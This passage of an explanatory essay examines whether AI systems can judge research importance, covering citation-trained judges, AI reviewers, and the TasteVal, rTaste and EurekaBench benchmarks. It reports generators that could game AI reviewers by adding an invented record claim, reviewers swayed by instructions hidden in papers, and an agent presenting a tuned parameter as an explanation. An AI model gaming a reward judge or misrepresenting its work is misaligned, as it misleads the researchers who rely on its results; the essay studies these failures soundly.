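Citations also reflect how convenient a paper is to use, and conference committees often honour different papers from the ones later readers cite. An AI judge trained on acceptances would therefore learn somewhat different habits from one trained on citations, and neither set of habits would be the same as recognising importance.

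### How to test a judge for a preference for records

The controls in Tong and colleagues' study cover authors, institutions and topics, but not whether an abstract claims a record. A test would be cheap. For each of $n$ pairs of abstracts $a_i$ and $b_i$, researchers would add a sentence to $a_i$ claiming a state-of-the-art result, and in a second version add a neutral sentence of the same length. The effect of the claim is

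$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(a_i^{\text{record}},\,b_i) - J(a_i^{\text{neutral}},\,b_i)\right]$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge picks the first paper and 0 otherwise. If the judge picked the first paper in 500 of 1,000 pairs with the neutral sentence and in 580 with the claim, the effect would be eight percentage points.

That would not prove the judge wrong, because papers that claim records may in fact get more citations. Researchers would need to compare the effect with how many more citations papers with such claims actually get than similar papers without them. They should also run the test on the model as it was before its citation training, and on human researchers. Even an accurate judge could be a bad source of reward, since a generator trained to maximize its scores could gain eight points by adding one invented sentence.

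### AI reviewers as a source of reward

Developers can also skip citations and have a language model review the ideas. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that do this. Google's AI co-scientist ranks hypotheses in a tournament judged by a language model, then develops the winners. Agent Laboratory grades its own manuscripts with a simulated conference reviewer.

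An AI reviewer is trained on the same abstracts and reviews as other language models, so it could easily favour record benchmark results as they do. He et al. cite evidence that language models also favour their own writing, change their rankings when the order of the options changes, and respond to instructions hidden in a paper. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites a study in which models asked to judge the soundness of research proposals were strongly biased towards approval. In another study, automated judges did little better than chance at matching experts' preferences.

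These faults matter more when the AI reviewer's scores are the reward for training another model. A person who reads one AI review can discount it, but a generator trained on thousands of them will learn to produce whatever the reviewer overrates. Physical experiments eventually check some of the AI co-scientist's winning hypotheses. They can show that a hypothesis is false, but not that a true one was worth testing.

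### TasteVal

Two benchmarks from October 2026 are meant to measure research judgement separately from coding skill. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. It supplies the problem and tests the other two.

The model under test acts as a researcher who can't write or run experiment code. It describes an experiment, a separate agent running Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out and reports back, and the researcher decides what to do next. The test has eight unpublished tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

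The main measure is a compute multiplier:

$$m = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed}}{\text{GPU hours the model needed}}$$

Both figures are the time taken to reach the same score, the lower of the two final scores. If an expert finished with a score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores have improved far more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months.

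This is good evidence that recent models choose useful experiments when the goal is a clear score. It can't show whether they confuse scores with importance, because the benchmark measures judgement by how quickly they reach a score.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. It labelled many as tuning or as new combinations of published methods, and a few as modifications of those methods. It found none with a component new to the literature. The human solutions had no new components either. Of these, 20% were tuning, 72% were combinations and 8% were modifications. Experts working with a fixed score and a limited budget also mostly recombine what they know.

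On four tasks, the team hid the scoring rule and told the models only that somebody would score their work. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion, but with so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. In almost every run, the models built their own test to measure progress. A sensible person would probably have done the same after being told that a hidden score existed, so this behavior doesn't necessarily show a compulsion to have a score.

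The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a gain was real. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied from run to run, and later ignored single improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A researcher who rarely does so would easily mistake a record set by luck for a real improvement, whether the record was its own or someone else's.

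### rTaste

Kanke's benchmark comes closer to testing the choice of problem. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once as a single agent and once as a team. Their instructions were to propose novel research inspired by the paper, with no score to beat. Before any experiment ran, each agent set a threshold for every experiment, estimated the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile it judged them. Other agents then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three language models audited the results.

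The auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. But in separate reviews, the same three models found that only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way most researchers would not think of. About two-thirds of all the experiments that ran built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction.

These figures count slightly against the idea that training text gives models a strong preference for setting benchmark records. With no score to raise, the agents devoted nearly a quarter of their proposals to checking other people's claims, which rarely earns much credit in the field. But Kanke didn't record how many of the other experiments aimed at a higher benchmark score, so the agents could still have a weaker preference.

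The agents were not very good at ranking their own proposals. The experiment they ranked first was the one the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment an agent wrote down first matched the auditors' top choice about as often. Agents tended to write their obvious ideas first and then rank them in roughly that order.

They also favoured experiments that were likely to work. The result passed its threshold for 47% of first choices and 29% of last choices. When the six models judged other agents' proposals, they chose an unobvious experiment that went beyond the paper as their first choice less often than random picking would have. A generator trained to score well with such judges would probably become more conventional. That failure would differ from chasing records, though the two could produce similar papers.

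Language models supplied all the labels in this study, and no human researchers did the same task. Two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. Human researchers might also put the obvious experiment first, especially if they knew that all five experiments would be run anyway.

### EurekaBench

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures insight separately from score. Its 26 problems, built with scientists, span six fields, including neuroscience, astrophysics and computer science. Each problem begins with a puzzling observation. The agent runs experiments, mostly in simulators, and submits a program that predicts new measurements and an explanation of the mechanism behind them.

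The program receives a score for predictive accuracy. To measure insight, the scientists wrote 306 yes-or-no questions about what a good explanation should make clear. On the flow of Antarctic ice shelves, for example, they asked about why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. Two language models check whether each answer follows from the agent's explanation, and they can run further experiments to do so.

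| | Predictive accuracy (%) | Insight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9 | 36.2 |
| Human scientists | 48.8 | 69.7 |

The best agents predicted nearly as well as the scientists but fell far behind them on insight. In one neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the strength of a connection between nerve cells until its model matched the target behaviour, then presented the adjusted model as an explanation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 predicted equally well but differed by 13 points on insight, so they would have tied on a benchmark that reported only accuracy.

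The instructions told the agents that another scientist would assess their insights as well as their predictions, so the gap can't come entirely from asking only for a score. But the agents may have valued insight and been bad at it, rather than mistaken accuracy for it. Claude Fable 5.1 also seems not to have claimed some of the insights in its work. Without access to the simulators, the judges could find only 22.7% of them, compared with 42.4% when they could explore its explanation further.

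The comparison favours the human scientists in some ways. They had whatever time their published research took, while each agent had four hours and one GPU. The insight questions also drew partly on what human scientists had already found, so an agent with a different but equally good insight would get no credit. But the expert reviews suggested that the AI judges sometimes scored the agents too highly.

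### The case against inheritance

The field's past verdicts reflect more than benchmark scores. Most accepted abstracts at the large conferences don't mention the state of the art. Some of the most cited papers introduced datasets, tools or ideas that others could use, so a model trained on citations would have many signals besides record results to learn from. Kale and colleagues' model predicted citations reasonably well from descriptions that were supposed to contain no results, so it must have relied mainly on something other than record claims.

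This makes the judge less likely to simply mistake record results for importance, but it would still learn to reward whatever else the verdicts reward. For example, it might favor fashionable topics. In areas such as computer vision, where abstracts mention the state of the art more often, claims of record results could still strongly influence its judgments.

People can also change the objective. On two problems, Geng and colleagues also told Claude Fable 5.1 that a good explanation should be useful for future research as well as accurate. The contribution of insight to its overall score rose by 10.0 percentage points on one problem and 7.9 on the other. When they gave it the insight questions themselves, the gains were 32.5 and 15.8 points. Anthropic's agents had also produced less familiar methods when a judge required novelty.

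These results suggest that score-chasing is partly a response to instructions, though they come from very few runs. The larger gains also depended on knowing the insights in advance, which Geng and colleagues point out is impossible in real research because its purpose is to find them. A general request for usefulness avoids this problem but is harder to check, and anyone who trains an agent on it will need a judge.

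The most practical reply is that people can choose the problems and leave the solving to machines, so the machines don't have to judge which problems matter. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

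Mathematics suits this division of labour unusually well because mathematicians have long kept lists of open problems and computers can check many of the proofs. Even so, Geng and colleagues, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, warn that a correct solution may bring little understanding and might even hinder it. Machine learning has fewer agreed open questions, and its closest equivalent to a public list of them is a list of benchmarks. If people choose problems from that list because records earn credit, the machine will work on the wrong problems without misjudging importance itself.

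### Can search do without a judge of importance?

Some researchers think ambitious goals can mislead a search, because the steps that lead to a discovery often look unrelated to it beforehand. In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described novelty search, which abandons the objective and rewards a program only for doing something new. If science could work this way, a machine could explore widely without being taught what is important, and people could collect whatever turned out to be useful.

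He and colleagues' 2026 paper defends something more limited than an argument of this kind, although its title suggests one. It compares automated research to fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds altered inputs to software to find bugs. Most inputs reveal no bugs, so a good fuzzer records which parts of the software each input reached and concentrates on inputs that reached new parts. This record, called coverage, guides the fuzzer long before it finds a bug.

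He and colleagues want research agents to have a similar signal, such as whether an experiment ruled out an explanation. The agent would use the signal to choose what to try next, and a separate check that it can't see would determine whether it had found anything. This search would be highly directed, and the paper's own evidence favours directed search over random search. In one comparison on a program called xmlwf, a fuzzer that used feedback to choose its changes satisfied 97.0% of the conditions it was trying to meet, while random changes satisfied 77.4%.

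He and colleagues give a research example in which an agent has to discover the laws of a simulated physical world. After each experiment, they gave the agent two readings that showed how badly its current law fitted its data and which conditions it had already tried. In a world with three hidden kinds of particle, the agent without these readings submitted a law whose explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. With the readings, it responded to the poor fit by looking for differences between the particles, and it scored 1.0 with a prediction error about 90 times smaller. They present these two runs as proof that the method can work, not as an evaluation of how often it does.

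The search used no judge of importance, but people had already decided that the agent should look for the law of that world. He and his colleagues say explicitly that their argument doesn't cover an agent that changes what counts as a problem or a discovery. Their final check also establishes only that a finding is true. Fuzzing has a similar difficulty, since many crashes that look different can have the same cause.

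A search with no chosen problem would leave people with a lot to sort through. Suppose an automated laboratory confirms 1,000 findings a month, 20 of which would change what other researchers can do, and people have time to read 50. If they choose at random, they will see one of the 20 on average. The agents in *rTaste* did roughly twice as well as a random pick, and a judge that good would raise the average to two.
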